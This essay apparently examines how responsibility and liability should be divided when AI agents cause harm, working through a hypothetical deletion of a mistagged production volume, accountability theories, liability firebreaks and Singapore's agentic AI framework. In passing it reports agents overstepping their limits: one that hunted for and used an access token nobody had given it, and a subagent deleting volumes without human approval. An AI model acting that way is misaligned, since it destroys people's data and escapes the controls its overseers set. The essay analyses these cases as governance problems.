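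In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had told staff to test valves in a way that cut corners.

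In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving.

Automation can also leave people less able to step in. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in planes where pilots mainly monitor the automation. An engineer who hasn't cleaned up storage by hand for a year may fail to recognise a production volume on a list.

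Amazon's explanation of its Cost Explorer outage as "user error" might be another example, but nobody outside the company knows how much control the engineer had. In an odd variation, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" for damage that might otherwise have been blamed on Railway's lack of an undo feature.

People can use the idea to excuse too much. Operators are sometimes careless, and the engineer who approved the deletion of "prod-bookings" couldn't fairly claim to be a crumple zone. Elish also says that not every automated system has one. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The operators had no way to see the fault, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries. A company that has lost a database could likewise examine its logs before blaming anyone.

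### Nobody responsible, or everybody

Matthias worries about cases in which nobody is responsible. In his view, people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between actions. He imagines a lift that learns from traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, and expects such gaps to widen as learning machines spread. Society can cover some of the losses through taxes and insurance.

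The mistagged volume is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the subagent's exact choice, but the company set the limits on that choice, and wrong labels are a common risk. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without warning buyers about it. The PocketOS agent comes closer to a gap because it searched for a token that nobody had given it, but people had still decided where to keep the token and what access it gave.

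Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. Kiener starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but walking away would be callous, and the parents are entitled to an explanation. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they weren't at fault.

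In Kiener's AI example, Carol's software makes a car speed up when its sensors misread a gap in the fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both have to answer for the crash, and neither can use the other as an excuse. If this is right, a click adds the engineer to the people who must answer for the volume, without removing the vendor, the colleague or the manager who refused to pay for snapshots.

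Kiener admits that it is impractical to question everyone who contributed, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for a suitable person to declare themselves responsible, so that others can hold them to it without singling anyone out.

Kiener separates the duty to answer from blame and legal liability, and suggests that people who answer to each other properly may have little need for blame. An obvious objection is that an explanation doesn't compensate anyone, and clients who have lost $200,000 would still want the money.

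In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. This might apply to an agent that could save only one of two clients' databases from a failing disk, since there may be no point in blaming anybody for the choice. It doesn't apply to the mistagged volume, which nobody had any reason to sacrifice.

### Dividing the bill by contribution

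If several parties are responsible, one option is to measure each one's contribution. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes breaking a harmful event down into the effects of different components and tracing each component to the party behind it. The entry $\mathbf{R}[p,\omega,d_k]$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives party $p$'s responsibility for event $\omega$ along dimension $d_k$. The weights $w_k$ set how much each dimension counts.

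Suppose responsibility is scored on two dimensions, causing the loss and failing to guard against it. The company scores 0.6 and 0.9, and the vendor scores 0.5 and 0.2. With equal weights, the company's total is 0.75 and the vendor's is 0.35. If they split the clients' $200,000 in that proportion, the vendor pays about $64,000. If causing the loss counts nine times as much as failing to guard against it, the totals become 0.63 and 0.47, and the vendor pays about $85,000.

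The extra $21,000 or so comes entirely from the choice of weights. The paper calls for recording the weights, which would be most useful if the parties had agreed on them before the loss. The scores are also a problem, because Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the engineer's request and the wrong tag the same score. Kiener would add that responsibility doesn't divide like a pie, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the bill.

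### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues want to settle more of the question of who is responsible in advance. In their framework, liability normally passes back along a chain of contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, A can claim from B for C's mistake, and B can then claim from C. But it may be unreasonable to expect the user to audit agents many steps down the chain.

They therefore tentatively suggest that contracts include "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They say irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, need stricter firebreaks.

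The orchestrator in the mistagged-volume case would reach a firebreak before handing over its order. If it accepted liability, it would need backing. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers backing from a sponsor, an insurer, or a stake deposited as collateral. It recommends relying on sponsors at first and gradually moving to insurance and stakes.

The vendor is the natural sponsor, but it might not want that responsibility. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 destroys data worth $500,000. The average cost is then $50 per deletion, or $350 for a clean-up of seven volumes. A vendor that charges $2,000 a month would lose money after six such clean-ups in a month, before counting any other costs. It would have to raise its price, buy insurance, or make the orchestrator stop and ask almost every time.

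Insurance would at least get the clients paid. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the sponsor, the auditors or the stake. The argument about fault would continue, but among firms better able to wait for the outcome.

A stake may not cover damage that is discovered late. In the version Tomašev and colleagues describe, a task counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. The company would notice a missing production volume within hours, but the tester whose volume was deleted in the same clean-up might not look for it for months. By then, a complaint could damage only the agent's reputation.

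An agent without a backer shouldn't be able to accept liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats harm caused by an AI with no identifiable owner as an accountability gap that needs fixing. One fix would be for companies to ignore any promise of liability that doesn't name a person or firm able to pay.

If the orchestrator stopped to ask instead, an engineer who clicked to approve a list of IDs would take over the vendor's risk without knowing it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability, so they would presumably not want such a click to count as new authority. It would be better to send the request to someone with the time and standing to refuse it, and to quote the order itself: "delete every staging volume with no server attached".

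### Singapore's framework

Singapore's approach gives people duties before anything goes wrong. It launched the first version of its framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, with an update on 5 June.

The framework holds that organisations which deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Within the organisation, it suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data access, while product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams would define the basic safeguards, and users would follow the rules and report problems. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary of the first version, adds that each agent should have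 a supervising person or department that authorises its actions.

In one of the framework's case studies, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft internal reports. The use case's owner remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight, while a technical team handles the prompts, tools and model updates. The company that lost the volume could have made the head of its storage team accountable in the same way as the use case's owner.

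Outside the organisation, the framework covers model developers, platform providers, the firms that build agent systems, and tool suppliers. Under it, deployers should set out each party's obligations in contracts and ask for narrow credentials and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide them, the deployer should consider another product or a more limited use. This partly answers the complaint that deployers can't inspect what they buy, though a small company may have little power to negotiate.

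The framework calls for human approval before data is permanently deleted, so the company clearly fell short by letting the subagent delete volumes without it. Responsibility for the wrong tag is less clear, because none of the duties suggested for the four internal groups includes keeping tags accurate. A company that copied the list might leave that job to nobody.

### The volume under each scheme

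The schemes differ most in what they make of an approval.

| Scheme | If nobody approved the deletion | If the engineer approved a list of IDs and tags |
|---|---|---|
| Division by contribution | The company and the vendor split the loss by score | The company's share probably rises, because its employee contributed too |
| Liability firebreak | The orchestrator's backer bears the whole loss | The company bears it, if the click counts as fresh authority |
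| Singapore's framework | The company is accountable and should have required approval | The company is still accountable and should check whether its approvals mean anything |

Singapore's framework is the fairest to the engineer, because a careless click doesn't release the company from its own duties. But it doesn't determine how much the clients receive or whether the vendor contributes. A firebreak is the clearest about who pays, but it is harsh on the vendor, which would pay for the whole loss even though the company applied the wrong tag.

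A company could combine the two by putting the head of the storage team in charge of approvals and writing into the vendor's contract that the vendor pays whenever the orchestrator deletes something without requesting approval. The vendor would probably agree only if the contract excluded data that the customer had mislabelled, and under that exclusion the company would again bear the loss of this volume.
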